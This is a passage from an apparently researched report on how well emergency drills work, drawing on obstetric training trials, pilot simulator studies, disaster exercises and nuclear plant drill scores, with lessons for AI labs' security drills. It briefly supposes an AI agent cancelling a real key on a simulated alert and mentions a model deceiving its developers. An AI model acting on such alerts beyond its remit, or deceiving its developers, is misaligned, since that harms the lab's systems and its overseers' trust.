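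An AI agent that monitors the incident channel and has permission to cancel keys might also act on a simulated alert and cancel a real key. The simplest precaution is to keep agents out of the drill's channel unless the lab is testing them.

Live exercises can also damage the systems they are supposed to protect. In an extreme case, the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 while operators were testing an emergency power arrangement. They had disabled several safety systems during the test. A lab revoking a key risks far less, but its engineers may also be tempted to switch off a safeguard that gets in the way of the drill.

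A live exercise should therefore start with one minor service during working hours, with an engineer ready to reverse the change. The planners should decide beforehand when to stop, for example if more than 1% of customers' requests fail. FEMA recommends a plan for pausing or cancelling an exercise if a real emergency interrupts it. The players need an agreed phrase, such as "real incident", that ends the drill immediately. Somebody outside the drill also has to keep watching the real alerts.

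Unannounced drills can upset people. *Impacts of School Shooter Drills on the Psychological Well-Being of American K-12 School Communities* (ElSherief, Saha and colleagues, 2021) compared social media posts from 114 school communities before and after shooter drills. Signs of stress and anxiety in the posts rose by 42%, and signs of depression by 39%. Cancelling a fake key is far less frightening than rehearsing a shooting, so these figures don't apply directly to labs. An insider drill in which an employee briefly believes she is under investigation is probably the most frightening kind a lab would run.

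A drill should never make anyone believe, even for five minutes, that they are a suspect or have lost their job. A lab can tell staff that a drill page will come at some point in the quarter, which keeps most of the surprise. It should let people opt out privately, for instance after a bereavement, and the controller should tell participants it is a drill as soon as the evaluators have their measurement.

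Drill paperwork is sensitive. The March scenario and its after-action report together describe several jobs that the lab had lost track of and a key that opens customers' files. A handbook template from ShakeOut, which organises earthquake drills, restricts the controllers' handbook to controllers and evaluators because it contains the scenario. A lab should do the same and also keep these files away from any AI assistant that searches company documents, since a player could ask it about the drill and learn the scenario. Once the repairs have passed their tests, the lab can safely share much more of the report with its own engineers, who are most likely to recognise the same fault elsewhere.

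## Do drills improve results in medicine and aviation?

Medicine offers the best test of whether practising for emergencies works, because hospitals face the same ones repeatedly and record what happens to each patient. Over four years, one English maternity unit had 562 births in which the baby's shoulder got stuck, while an AI lab might go that long without a serious theft. Practice has changed what hospital staff do in some emergencies, and several hospitals recorded fewer injuries afterwards, but large trials have mostly failed to reproduce those gains in patients' health.

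Crashes are too rare for aviation researchers to count outcomes in the same way, but researchers can use a realistic simulator to test how airline pilots respond when an emergency differs from the ones they practiced.

### Newborn injuries in Bristol

In 2000 Southmead Hospital in Bristol began a one-day course in which midwives and doctors rehearse childbirth emergencies together. The course grew into a package called PROMPT (Practical Obstetric Multi-Professional Training), which hospitals in many countries now use.

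*Does Training in Obstetric Emergencies Improve Neonatal Outcome?* (Draycott, Sibanda and colleagues, 2006) compared 8,430 births before a training course with 11,030 after it. One measure was the Apgar score, which rates a newborn's breathing, heart rate and other signs of health out of 10. The rate of scores below 7 five minutes after birth fell from 86.6 to 44.6 per 10,000, according to *Ochsner Obstetrics and Gynecology Simulation Program*, a review by a US hospital that runs its own drills. Brain injury from lack of oxygen fell from 27.3 to 13.6 per 10,000.

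The second result is based on few babies. *Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)*, a review of 42 studies by Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues (2025), reports 23 cases before the course and 15 after. Moderate and severe brain injuries, the ones that matter most, fell from 16 to 11. If the training had no effect, a difference at least that large would still occur about 9% of the time.

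The evidence is clearer for shoulder dystocia, an emergency in which the baby's head is out but a shoulder is caught behind the mother's pubic bone. Pulling hard on the head can damage the brachial plexus, the nerves that run from the neck to the arm, and some babies never regain full use of the arm. Safer techniques include bending the mother's legs back towards her chest to tilt the pelvis.

*Improving Neonatal Outcome Through Practical Shoulder Dystocia Training* (Draycott, Crofts and colleagues, 2008) found that injuries at birth fell from 9.3% of shoulder dystocia cases to 2.3% after training. *Prevention of brachial plexus injury* (Crofts and colleagues, 2015) extended the comparison to twelve years of training. It put nerve injuries before the course at 7.4% of cases, so the 9.3% probably includes other injuries, such as broken bones. The last column of the table shows the 2015 paper's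 injury counts divided by the births that Papageorgiou and colleagues list for the same years.

| Period | Cases in which staff used a recognised technique | Nerve injuries | Injuries per 100 cases | Injuries per 10,000 births |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–99 (before the course) | 46.3% | 24 | 7.4 | 15.1 |
| 2001–04 | 92% | 6 | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 2009–12 | 99.8% | 7 | 1.3 | 4.1 |

The last column is useful because staff who have just rehearsed an emergency may notice and record it more often. Recorded shoulder dystocia rose from 2.0% of births before the course to 3.3% in 2009–12. If the extra cases were mild and used to go unrecorded, injuries per case would fall even if babies fared no better. Injuries per birth still fell by about 70% after the course began. But the later drop from 2.3 to 1.3 injuries per 100 cases nearly disappears when measured per birth, so it may be mostly due to better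 record-keeping.

A Helsinki study shows the same effect. After weekly three-hour training sessions, permanent nerve injuries fell from 43.5% of recorded shoulder dystocia cases to 6.0%, according to MDedge's *Simulation training on management of shoulder dystocia reduces incidence of permanent BPBI* (2022). But recorded cases had tripled, which accounts for part of that drop. As a share of all births, permanent injuries fell from 0.05% to 0.02%, a drop of 60% rather than 86%.

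A general improvement in care is unlikely to explain the Bristol figures, because the use of recognised techniques doubled within a few years of the course and injuries fell in the specific emergency that staff had practised. It is still the main alternative explanation, since care was changing in other ways and researchers had no untrained hospital for comparison.

Staff also responded faster to real cases of cord prolapse, in which the umbilical cord slips out ahead of the baby and gets squeezed. The time from diagnosis to delivery fell from 25 minutes to 14. There were only 34 cases before the training and 28 after, too few to tell whether the babies did better as a result.

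The people who reported these gains had a stake in them. *Delivering better birthdays*, the University of Bristol's account of its own impact, describes paid licences for PROMPT and a birthing mannequin that had sold more than 5,000 units at over £3,000 each. This makes tests at other hospitals more important, though it isn't a good reason to dismiss the injury counts.

### Trials in the Netherlands and Scotland

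*Simulation-based team training for multi-professional obstetric care teams to improve patient outcome* (Fransen, van de Ven and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial, known as TOSTI, that randomly assigned 24 Dutch maternity units either to send staff to a simulation centre for one day or to carry on as usual. The day focused on teamwork and used crew resource management, an approach airlines developed for cockpit crews. 471 staff attended.

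The researchers then followed 28,657 women for a year. The odds ratio for their main measure, which combined several serious complications, was 1.0, meaning the odds of a bad outcome were the same in both groups. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.80 to 1.3.

Shoulder dystocia was again the exception. The odds of injury from it were half as high in the trained group (odds ratio 0.50, interval 0.25 to 0.99). This result would be weak on its own, since the interval almost includes 1 and this was one of several outcomes, but it is more convincing because it matches the Bristol result.

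The trained units were also more than twice as likely to use invasive treatment for severe bleeding. This could mean that mothers were worse off, or that staff were acting sooner, as the course had taught them. According to Papageorgiou and colleagues, a later cost analysis of the trial was based on the second explanation and left severe bleeding out of its measure of harm. That may be right, but the treatments include removing the womb, and it would be more reassuring if the researchers had decided how to count them before the trial.

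A second Dutch study, *Effect of a cluster randomised team training intervention*, also tested team training based on crew resource management. It covered five hospitals, the surrounding midwifery practices and 8,123 women, and found no effect on harm to mothers or babies.

The largest test of PROMPT itself was a Scottish trial called THISTLE, which Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues describe in *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland*. Twelve maternity units were due to start the training at different, randomly chosen times, so researchers could compare units that had started with units still waiting, and allow for changes that affected all of Scotland. The trial covered 87,204 births, and the main outcome was again an Apgar score below 7 at five minutes.

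The raw rate of low scores rose from 1.32% before training to 1.59% after. After the researchers adjusted for the trend over time, units assigned to training had somewhat lower odds of a low score (odds ratio 0.79, interval 0.63 to 1.01), but chance could explain the difference. Some units started training early, others started late, and two never started. In a reanalysis using the actual start dates, the apparent benefit disappeared (odds ratio 1.01, interval 0.84 to 1.22).

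The first analysis keeps the benefit of random assignment but counts some untrained units as trained. The second uses the right dates, but units chose when to start, and those that started late may differ from the others in ways that also affect babies. The programme, as Scottish hospitals carried it out, probably made little or no difference to this outcome. Papageorgiou and colleagues list the trial under "worsened outcomes", which is unfair because neither adjusted analysis found that the training did harm.

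*Simulation-based obstetric team training to improve the overall outcome*, a 2020 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, covered eight randomised trials. It concluded that training probably improves how teams perform in practice, but may make little or no difference to combined measures of harm to mothers and babies. Papageorgiou and colleagues also describe a wider Cochrane review from 2019, of 11 trials in obstetrics, trauma, resuscitation and newborn care. It found that interactive emergency training may make little or no difference to survival, though the reviewers had low confidence in the evidence.

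The 2025 review by Papageorgiou and colleagues is much more favourable. They report that 37 of 42 studies found improvements and conclude that PROMPT works if hospitals use the authentic materials and repeat the training every year. Counting favourable studies is a poor way to combine evidence, though, because a trial with 87,204 births counts the same as a small study of simulated deliveries. The reviewers also run PROMPT at their own hospital in Hannover. They say it substantially reduced harm there, but nerve injuries fell from 7 in 48 shoulder dystocia cases to 1 in 23, a difference that chance could easily produce.

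Supporters of PROMPT can fairly object that the Scottish trial used a diluted version, but most hospitals would probably dilute it too. The Bristol results bear on whether one determined organisation can improve by rehearsing well, while the Scottish trial bears on whether instructing many organisations to rehearse will improve them. A regulator considering compulsory drills should therefore give more weight to the Scottish trial.

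### Why a local success may not spread

The simplest explanation is that too few people took part. Papageorgiou and colleagues note that good results elsewhere came from units that trained 90–95% of their staff within a year, and that Scottish units probably didn't reach this level. This is uncertain because the researchers had no reliable count of the staff in each unit. Eight units in the Australian state of Victoria introduced PROMPT, but only about half their staff were trained. Apgar scores there improved at one minute after birth but not at five, and the average hospital stay shortened by about an hour and a half.

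The share of staff who are trained matters more when people work in teams. Suppose an emergency needs four people, picked at random from the staff. The chance that all four are trained is about 6% if half the staff are trained, and about 81% if 95% are.

Hospitals also changed the course. Some Scottish units left out the sessions on monitoring the baby's heartbeat, and some programmes dropped shoulder dystocia, the part with the best evidence. Hospitals had limited help setting up the course, and a separate national programme competed for their attention. In Bristol, releasing staff from their normal work accounted for about 89% of the programme's cost, which may help explain why busy units cut sessions.

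The kind of training may also matter. *The active components of effective training in obstetric emergencies*, a 2009 commentary by Siassakos, Crofts and colleagues, reports that aviation-style teamwork courses on their own had not improved birth outcomes, while courses that built teamwork into practice for specific obstetric emergencies had. The Dutch trials, which came later, fit this pattern fairly well. Some of the commentary's authors developed PROMPT, so they were not neutral.

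Late adopters may also have less to gain. Before the course, Bristol staff used a recognised technique in fewer than half of shoulder dystocia cases. By the time Scotland began its trial in 2014, these techniques had been in national guidance for years, and a unit that already uses them in 90% of cases has little room to improve.

Finally, the early successes may partly be luck. If 100 hospitals that average ten birth injuries a year all introduced a course that had no effect, about seven would still record five or fewer injuries the following year by chance alone. Those seven could truthfully report that injuries had halved, and they would be more likely than the other 93 to publish a paper.

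Luck affects the results even more when a hospital starts training after an unusually bad year, because a more normal year tends to follow whatever the hospital does. *Impact of Structured Shoulder Dystocia Training on Rates of Neonatal Injuries* (Saylor, Dria and colleagues, 2026) describes a Texas hospital that introduced drills because staff were worried about a rise in birth injuries in 2023. Births with both shoulder dystocia and an injury then fell from 0.45% to 0.18% of deliveries, but the difference was not statistically significant.

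The same thing could happen at a company that starts holding drills after an embarrassing breach. Fewer incidents the following year would be very weak evidence that the drills worked.

### Practice resuscitations

Many hospitals run mock codes, which are unannounced drills where staff treat a mannequin for cardiac arrest. Andreatta and colleagues (2011, *Pediatric Critical Care Medicine*) followed a US children's hospital that introduced them. Survival after real cardiac arrests rose to about 50% as the number of mock codes increased, and stayed there for three years. But anything else that improved over the same years could also have caused the rise. *Improved Code Team Performance and Outcomes*, a 2024 study from another children's unit, points out that Andreatta and colleagues didn't report where in the hospital the arrests happened. This matters because more than 90% of children's cardiac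 arrests in hospital occur in intensive care, where good resuscitation is easier to achieve.

Josey and colleagues (2018), in the journal *Resuscitation*, compared hospitals within one US health system. About 43% of patients survived a cardiac arrest at hospitals that participated more actively in mock codes (cardiac arrest drills), against about 32% at less active ones, a difference of about one extra survivor for every nine arrests. The study did not randomly assign hospitals to hold more drills, so the gap may reflect better management in general or patients who were less ill.

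The 2024 study is more informative about how drills might help. It covered mock codes held from 2015 in a unit for children with heart disease, and measured how quickly staff gave adrenaline in both the drills and real arrests. Staff got faster in both, and survival improved. This at least connects practice to the same action in a real emergency. But the study has no comparison group, and heart care for children changed in other ways over those years.

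Smaller studies can show little about survival. *The Impact of Mock Code Simulation on the Resuscitation Practice* compared 13 children who had a cardiac arrest before a hospital began mock codes with 19 who had one afterwards. Staff started resuscitation sooner in the second group. But in a group of 13, one death changes the survival rate by almost eight percentage points.

### Checklists in a simulated operating theatre

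The strongest randomised result in this area concerns written instructions. In *Simulation-Based Trial of Surgical-Crisis Checklists*, Arriaga, Bader and colleagues (2013) put 17 operating-theatre teams from three US hospitals through 106 simulated crises, such as severe bleeding or a cardiac arrest during surgery. Each team had checklists for some crises, chosen at random, and worked from memory in the others. Teams missed 6% of the life-saving steps with checklists and 23% without.

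Because the same teams worked under both conditions, differences in skill can't explain the result. The main doubt is whether the result would hold for real patients. The teams knew researchers were watching, and a checklist was already in the room, whereas in a real crisis somebody has to remember it exists and find it. The scoring also somewhat favoured the checklists, because they listed the steps the researchers were counting.

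This trial shows that a drill can be a good way to test a playbook, but it doesn't show that drills work, since every team was in a simulation. A lab could copy the design by giving half its teams a new playbook for a stolen key and the other half the old one, then counting the steps each team misses.

Another simulation study, by Papageorgiou and colleagues, is useful for deciding what observers should record. Nineteen teams of six treated an actor simulating eclampsia, a dangerous kind of seizure in pregnancy. In the teams that gave the right drug within ten minutes, somebody named the emergency out loud sooner than in the other teams, and people more often confirmed that they had heard an instruction and carried it out. Team members' scores on a knowledge test did not predict their team's speed. With only 19 teams, the evidence is suggestive at best, but it is a reason not to replace a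 drill with an online quiz.

### Familiar emergencies that surprise pilots

Airline pilots probably rehearse emergencies more thoroughly than people in any other civilian job. *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (Casner, Geven and Williams, 2013) tested how well this prepares them for emergencies that begin in an unfamiliar way. The study put 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. According to *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle* (2023), the emergencies were a stall (in which the wings stop producing enough lift), a sudden change of wind near the ground, and an engine failure on take-off. Pilots practise all of these.

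*How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a press release about a study of 18 pilots, reports that all of them responded correctly when emergencies happened as they do in training. When the same emergencies happened in unfamiliar ways, the pilots took longer to respond and often struggled or made critical errors.

The pilots knew the procedures, because they had just carried them out. Geven argued that they lacked practice in recognising an emergency in its different forms. Pilots skip that step in routine training because they are told what is about to happen. Casner's advice was to "change it up and sometimes take them by surprise."

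The study was small, and the unfamiliar versions may have been harder to fly. It also had no group of untrained pilots, who might have done far worse, so it doesn't show that the usual training is useless. But it shows that a perfect score in a predictable drill is poor evidence of how someone will cope with a surprise.

An older NASA report (Gawron and Jones, 2002) suggests that pilots also gain little from practising one emergency when they face a different one. All 40 pilots in the study recovered from dangerous wind shear, for which pilots train specifically. But few knew how to use a banked turn to recover when the aircraft's nose was too high, and recoveries from stalls caused by ice were inadequate.

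In 2018, Dutch researchers compared predictable and unpredictable training with 20 airline pilots in a simulator at Delft University of Technology. All the pilots spent about half an hour practising engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar light aircraft. An instructor told ten of them which failure was coming and repeated each one several times in the same form. Each time the other ten met a new failure, they knew only that something would go wrong. Their failures came in a mixed order, and the researchers varied the wind, the timing and the side of the aircraft that failed.

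Both groups then flew a test scenario that neither had practised. At a different airport, one engine gradually lost power during take-off, and later the rudder lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the other eight in that group lost control in the air.

The difference is very large, but it comes from 20 pilots tested soon after practice, so it may not last. The assignment was not fully random, because the researchers moved three pilots to balance the groups. Three pilots in the varied group also happened to lose control during practice, which may have taught them about the exact danger they faced later, but the result remained significant when the researchers excluded them.

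Before the main test, each pilot faced a false reading from the airspeed indicator, a problem unrelated to the failures they had practised. The two groups coped about equally well. Varied practice seems to have taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, rather than how to stay calm in any emergency.

### What this means for scripted drills

If every stolen-key drill begins with an alert that a key has been stolen, the engineers practise cancelling keys but not recognising when they need to. The planners can change the first sign each time while keeping the underlying problem the same. One drill might open with an unexpected cloud bill, another with a customer who can see somebody else's files, and a third with a slow server. A few should be harmless faults, so players can't assume that every odd event is an attack.

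Scores will probably fall at first, as Schmidt and Bjork's review would predict. In the Delft experiment, the pilots who had varied practice were slower to identify failures during practice but did far better in the test.

The equal results on the airspeed problem also suggest that practising many versions of a key theft won't prepare a team for a model that starts deceiving its developers, which needs its own drill. The pilots in Delft were experienced, so an engineer who has never cancelled a key should probably do it a few times with clear instructions before facing a surprise drill.

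### Which links in the chain hold up?

These studies cover the five steps from a drill to a better real response very unevenly. They offer little evidence on the first two, finding a fault and repairing it. The *Ochsner* review describes a committee that runs simulations every other month and deals with the safety problems staff raise afterwards. This is sensible, but the major trials didn't measure whether such repairs helped patients. If much of a drill's value comes from repairs, a one-day course at a distant simulation centre would miss that value, because the hospital's broken equipment isn't there.

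The evidence on retaining skills is mixed. The University of Bristol reports that in an earlier randomised trial, staff kept their improved skills and knowledge for at least 12 months, though these were tested only in simulations. *Does the effect of one-day simulation team training in obstetric emergencies decline* (van de Ven, Fransen and colleagues) splits the Dutch trial's results into quarters. It found a statistically significant reduction in shoulder dystocia injuries only in the first three months, and so recommends repeating the training every three months. That recommendation rests on very few injuries, roughly two in the trained group and nine in the other. The later quarters may have had too few injuries to show a continuing benefit.

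*Effects of Resuscitation and Simulation Team Training on the Outcome of Neonates*, a 2025 study from South Tyrol in northern Italy, suggests that frequent practice may not be necessary. Newborns with brain injury from lack of oxygen did better after staff trained in resuscitation, and the benefit seemed to persist through a year in which the hospitals couldn't hold any training. However, the study included only 61 babies across three groups. Quarterly practice is a reasonable precaution, but nobody has shown that it improves outcomes for real patients more than a yearly session does.

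Aviation provides good evidence for the fourth step, that the real incident has to be similar enough to the drill. Casner and colleagues showed that even a small change can throw off experienced people, and the Delft experiment suggests that planners can widen the range of incidents a drill prepares people for.

The evidence for the last step, a better outcome, is real but narrow. Training probably improves what medical teams do, and the evidence from Bristol, Helsinki and the Dutch trial makes it likely that practising for shoulder dystocia prevents injuries. That emergency has a known set of effective actions, staff often failed to use them, and using them protects the baby within minutes. Studies that measured broader outcomes after broader training mostly found no clear benefit.

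## Do exercised plans work better in disasters?

Disasters are much harder to study than births. A city may face one major flood or bombing in a generation, and researchers can't randomly assign cities to rehearse for it. Most studies of disaster exercises therefore measure what participants say or do during the exercise. The evidence on real responses comes mainly from a few disasters that people had recently rehearsed for. In several of them, the exercise exposed the faults that later hampered the response, but the people responsible didn't fix them in time.

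### Evidence from reviews

In *What is the value of health emergency preparedness exercises?* (2017), Skryabina and colleagues reviewed 86 studies, mostly from the United States. After an exercise, participants knew more about emergency procedures and felt more competent and confident. Organisations most often benefited by learning about gaps in their plans. But only a few studies looked at long-term effects on people's work or on the response to a real emergency, so the reviewers couldn't tell whether the gains lasted or improved anyone's response.

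*Identifying what components of full-scale emergency exercises improve disaster response learning* (Waring, Moisi and colleagues, 2024) examined 31 studies of full-scale exercises, the largest and most expensive kind. It reports that participants communicated better, understood their roles better and felt less stress. They learned more when the scenario was realistic, when a debrief returned to the exercise's aims, and when the exercise was long enough for them to review and correct what they had done. These findings are useful to planners, but they cover what people learn and don't show whether exercises help more people survive a disaster.

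Ledbury, Glasgow and Tallach (2022) reviewed research on mass-casualty simulations in *Learning From Simulating Mass Casualty Events*. They screened 6,883 titles and found 22 suitable articles, none of them a randomised trial. Only 13 mentioned any change that organisers had made or intended to make as a result of the exercise. The exercises in the other nine may have led to changes that the articles didn't report. Still, the reviewers suspect that many organisers treat the exercise as the goal in itself, perhaps because it takes so much work to prepare.

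Ledbury and colleagues also recommend carrying out every step for real where possible. A nurse who only pretends to fetch a cupboard key won't discover that she doesn't know where the key is.

There is some evidence that frequent exercises help, but it comes from performance in another exercise rather than in a disaster. Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013), in *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance*, scored hospitals during a statewide tabletop exercise about hazardous materials. Hospitals that had taken part in at least three exercises in the previous three years did significantly better. The hospital's size and the number of recent training courses its staff had attended made no difference, which suggests that exercises taught something the courses didn't. But hospitals may partly have learned how to do well in exercises. The better scores may also reflect that well-run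 hospitals sign up for more exercises.

*Managing infectious mass casualty incidents in port environments* (2026) reports that participants in a German-style series of command and field exercises rated their own abilities higher afterwards. Only 17 people completed the ratings for the field exercise, and it is not known how the participants would handle a real outbreak on a ship.

### Manchester's hospitals in 2017

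On 22 May 2017 a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena as a concert was ending. Less than two months earlier, the city's health services had held two exercises on very similar attacks. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises in the response*, studied whether the exercises had helped.

The first exercise, Elsa, was a tabletop for 108 people, most of them commanders. The second, Socrates, ran in real time and simulated a bombing and shooting at Manchester Airport with 187 casualties. Staff moved symbols for patients around whiteboards that represented hospital departments.

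Both exercises tested a new plan for distributing casualties, which set in advance how many badly injured people each hospital would take so that ambulance controllers wouldn't have to phone round for beds. The plan was still a draft when the bomb went off, but health leaders decided to use it that night. One interviewee said they wouldn't have done so without the confidence Socrates had given them.

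The researchers later surveyed 86 health workers, of whom 79 had responded in Manchester and seven had responded to two attacks in London. The researchers compared the 36 who had been to a recent exercise with the 50 who hadn't.

| Question | Had exercised | Had not | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How well training had prepared them (average rating) | 3.61 | 3.06 | Yes |
| How well they responded (average rating) | 4.06 | 3.94 | No |
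| Whether their main role was clear | 92% | 90% | No |
| Their organisation's command and coordination (average rating) | 4.33 | 4.30 | No |
| Their organisation's internal communication (average rating) | 3.86 | 4.00 | No |

People who had taken part in exercises felt better prepared but didn't rate their own performance higher. The survey asked 18 such questions, and only the one about personal training showed a significant difference. That difference is probably not a fluke. Its *p*-value was 0.001, and if exercises had no effect and the questions were independent, there would be about a 2% chance of at least one result that strong.

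Skryabina and colleagues relied on a survey in which people judged themselves months later, so they overstate their results when they call them "strong objective evidence" that the exercises improved the response. Three of the researchers also worked for the Public Health England department that had delivered the exercises, although they weren't on the delivery teams.

But the survey could also have missed a real benefit. Staff who hadn't exercised said they had relied on colleagues who had, which would narrow the gap between the two groups. If the new plan helped, it would have helped both groups, so comparing them wouldn't show that benefit.

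The interviews are more persuasive, because staff described specific changes they had made. The Socrates exercise had revealed a problem with blood supplies, which the hospital fixed before the attack. One doctor said they had learned from the exercise to keep space in the operating theatres for head injuries, so they chose patients differently that night. The interviewees believed that changes like these had saved lives, and they may well be right, though nobody can say how many patients would have died without them.

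The timing was also unusually favourable. Staff said the exercise was still fresh in their minds, and one doubted she would have done as well six months later.

The Socrates exercise also suggests that exercises can be useful without actors and ambulances. *Benefits of low-fidelity simulations like Emergo Train System (ETS)* (Ratwatte, Skryabina and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 36 studies and found that whiteboard exercises produced similar kinds of learning to live ones. The reviewers didn't grade the quality of the studies, and only six covered whiteboard exercises. But it seems plausible that a whiteboard is realistic enough for practising decisions about where to send patients.

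### Manchester's police and firefighters

The police and fire services had also rehearsed. In May 2016 they took part in Winchester Accord, a simulated terrorist attack at a Manchester shopping centre. Two problems from that exercise recurred a year later in the response to the Manchester Arena bombing.

In the exercise, the force duty officer, the police inspector who takes initial command of a major incident, had more to do than one person could manage. On the night of the real attack, another inspector in that role was struggling within 26 minutes and other services could hardly reach him by phone, according to Police Professional's *Police inspector in charge of bombing response ‘overburdened by number of tasks’*. The inspector denied that he was overwhelmed, but Sir John Saunders, the chairman of the public inquiry, said he "simply had too much to do."

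Firefighters had also arrived an hour and a half late in the exercise. A lawyer for bereaved families told the inquiry that firefighters took more than two hours to reach the arena in the real attack (The Independent, *Manchester Arena inquiry*).

Greater Manchester Police had at least two other chances to notice that it relied too heavily on its force duty officer. In July 2016, an exercise called Sherman simulated an attack in the room where the bomb later exploded, The Independent reports. About six months before the bombing, the police inspectorate warned the force about this reliance, according to *Manchester Arena bombing inquiry* (Ng, 2021). The force has since admitted that it failed to act on lessons from exercises that could have reduced the officer's workload.

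The hospitals and the police responded to the same bomb on the same night, which allows a rare comparison. Both had rehearsed something close to the real attack, but only the hospitals used what they had learned. The comparison is imperfect because treating patients in a hospital is a different job from entering a building that may contain another bomber, and because the hospitals' exercises were more recent. Still, it is hard to blame the police failure on a lack of exercises or on a scenario that nobody had imagined.

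After the attack, the emergency services fixed problems that they could have fixed a year earlier. They got a dedicated phone line to the force duty officer and a shared radio channel, which control rooms test three times a day, according to Greater Manchester Fire and Rescue Service's *GMFRS improvements since 2017*.

### Hurricane Pam and Hurricane Katrina

In July 2004, more than 300 officials spent a week planning for Hurricane Pam, a fictional storm that flooded New Orleans. Hurricane Katrina flooded the city 13 months later. *Hurricane Pam*, a chapter of the US Senate's 2006 report on Katrina, explains what happened between the exercise and the storm.

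A scenario can identify what a city needs even if it badly misjudges the size of the disaster. The planners foresaw most of the major problems, including widespread flooding, failing hospital generators, rescue workers who were victims themselves, and 200,000 to 300,000 people who would need evacuating after the storm. But their estimate of 67,000 deaths was far too high. Katrina killed more than 1,800 people, according to the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Here's what we need to do to prevent another pandemic* (2021).

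Pam took place before there was a plan to test. Louisiana asked FEMA for money in August 2000 but didn't get the exercise funded until March 2004. The planners then had about six weeks to prepare, so they decided to hold the exercise first and write the plan from its results. To cut costs, they dropped six topics, including evacuation before the storm, which officials thought other plans already covered.

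| Problem | Preparation through Pam | Result in Katrina |
|---|---|---|
| Rescuing people from the water | Rescuers would leave people on dry ground, and vehicles would take them on to medical sites | Rescuers saved thousands, but many then waited for days without food or water |
| Medical care | Planners designed temporary sites for sorting and treating patients | Medical staff used these sites |
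| Transport after the storm | A timeline called for 600 buses and 1,200 drivers 50 hours before landfall | No level of government had arranged them |
| Evacuating hospitals | Planners foresaw the problem but found no solution | Hospitals were not ready for a full evacuation |
| Evacuating the city beforehand | Dropped from the exercise | Most people got out, but the mandatory order for New Orleans came only 19 hours before landfall |

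The shortage of buses did the most to undermine the rest of the plan, because the rescue system depended on them. Planners knew about the problem by July 2005, when participants at a workshop said they had done less than 10% of the transport planning. The city's emergency chief told them that he had reserved buses but lacked qualified drivers. A contractor delivered the draft transport plan to FEMA on 27 August, two days before Katrina struck.

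More time might have helped. A follow-up workshop planned for September 2004 was delayed because FEMA couldn't find $15,000 for travel, about 1% of the $1.5 million it eventually committed to the project. The Senate report also faults Louisiana, which could have paid the $15,000 itself. But the workshop might have produced only another document, and someone still needed to sign contracts for buses and drivers.

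Officials did get some value from Pam. FEMA staff passed around copies of the draft before the storm, and the official in charge of the federal response in Louisiana brought in the contractor's planners to remind people what they had agreed. The head of the contracting company told the Senate that Pam had saved lives. She had an interest in thinking so, but FEMA's former head of response also believed things would have gone worse without it.

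The House Select Committee's *A Failure of Initiative* (2006) calls the follow-up "incomplete" and finds that the Defense Department hadn't applied the lessons of its own joint exercises either. The Senate's *Hurricane Katrina* concludes that officials had some success with concepts from the drafts but ignored or failed to apply many of the warnings.

### Exercise Cygnus and Covid-19

In October 2016 the UK government spent three days rehearsing for a severe flu pandemic in an exercise called Cygnus. Its final report found that the country's preparations were "not currently sufficient" for a severe pandemic, according to *Lloyd*, an article by Peters in a local government magazine. The report also raised doubts about whether social care could expand fast enough, and both concerns proved justified in 2020.

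The government followed up some of this by setting up a Pandemic Flu Readiness Board in 2017 and drafting emergency legislation, which it later adapted for the Coronavirus Act. But much of the work was slow or unfinished. In February 2018, for instance, the board recognised that plans needed to explain who counted as vulnerable in a pandemic, but the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Full Report* (2024) found that officials didn't do enough about it. When Covid-19 arrived, most plans still didn't define vulnerable groups, and the others considered only medical conditions. Preparations for a possible no-deal Brexit had also taken staff away from pandemic planning.

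According to Peters, the Inquiry heard that the government kept the lessons of Cygnus from local government. Councils in England needed those lessons because they are responsible for social care, one of the areas that had worried the exercise's organisers.

The scenario left other weaknesses untested. Cygnus began several weeks into a flu pandemic, when the virus had already spread widely, so officials had little reason to practise stopping an outbreak by testing people and tracing their contacts. Alice, a smaller exercise earlier that year, used a coronavirus and did raise contact tracing and quarantine. But the UK's only national pandemic strategy, from 2011, was written for flu. It was meant to be flexible enough for other diseases.

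The Inquiry criticises the government for assessing risks without checking what the country could do about them. Its example is that a new virus would have posed a smaller risk if the UK had been able to test, trace and isolate people on a large scale.

Fixing every flaw that Cygnus exposed in the flu plans might not have prevented the failures of 2020, because the country might still have lacked mass testing. Better follow-up would probably have helped most with the problems that flu and Covid-19 share, such as finding enough social care and protecting vulnerable people.

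### Scores for US nuclear plants

US nuclear plants have something that cities and governments mostly lack, a regular public score for their emergency drills. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees the plants, counts how often staff do three jobs correctly and on time:

- classifying how serious the emergency is;
- notifying state and local authorities;
- recommending what the public should do, such as leaving the area or staying indoors.

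Staff generally have 15 minutes for each job. The score is the percentage of successes over the previous two years, including drills, larger exercises and any real emergencies. A plant needs at least 90% for the top rating, green. Its rating falls to white below that and to yellow below 70%, and a lower rating can bring extra inspections. The NRC also tracks the share of key emergency staff who have taken part in a drill, exercise or real event within two years, with a target of 80%.

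Inspectors also check whether the plant's own review of an exercise catches the important mistakes. A plant gets into more trouble for missing a mistake than for making one and reporting it, so its reviewers have a reason to be honest. FEMA separately evaluates the state and local authorities, which must fix serious failures and show that they have done so.

These scores can show whether a plant's staff are getting slower or less accurate, and whether the people on the emergency rota have practised. They are a weaker measure of the whole response. If staff succeed at each of the three jobs 90% of the time, and the failures are independent, they complete all three correctly only about 73% of the time (0.9³). A team that handles easy scenarios perfectly but fails the hard ones can still have a good average. A correct recommendation to evacuate also does not show that the roads can carry the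 traffic.

The larger problem is that nobody can check the scores against serious accidents. The worst accident at a US nuclear plant, at Three Mile Island in 1979, helped bring about the current exercise rules. Around a hundred US reactors have operated in the more than four decades since without another accident on that scale. Nearly all the real emergencies that enter the scores are minor, so comparing results in those events with results in drills would mostly test how well staff handle small problems.

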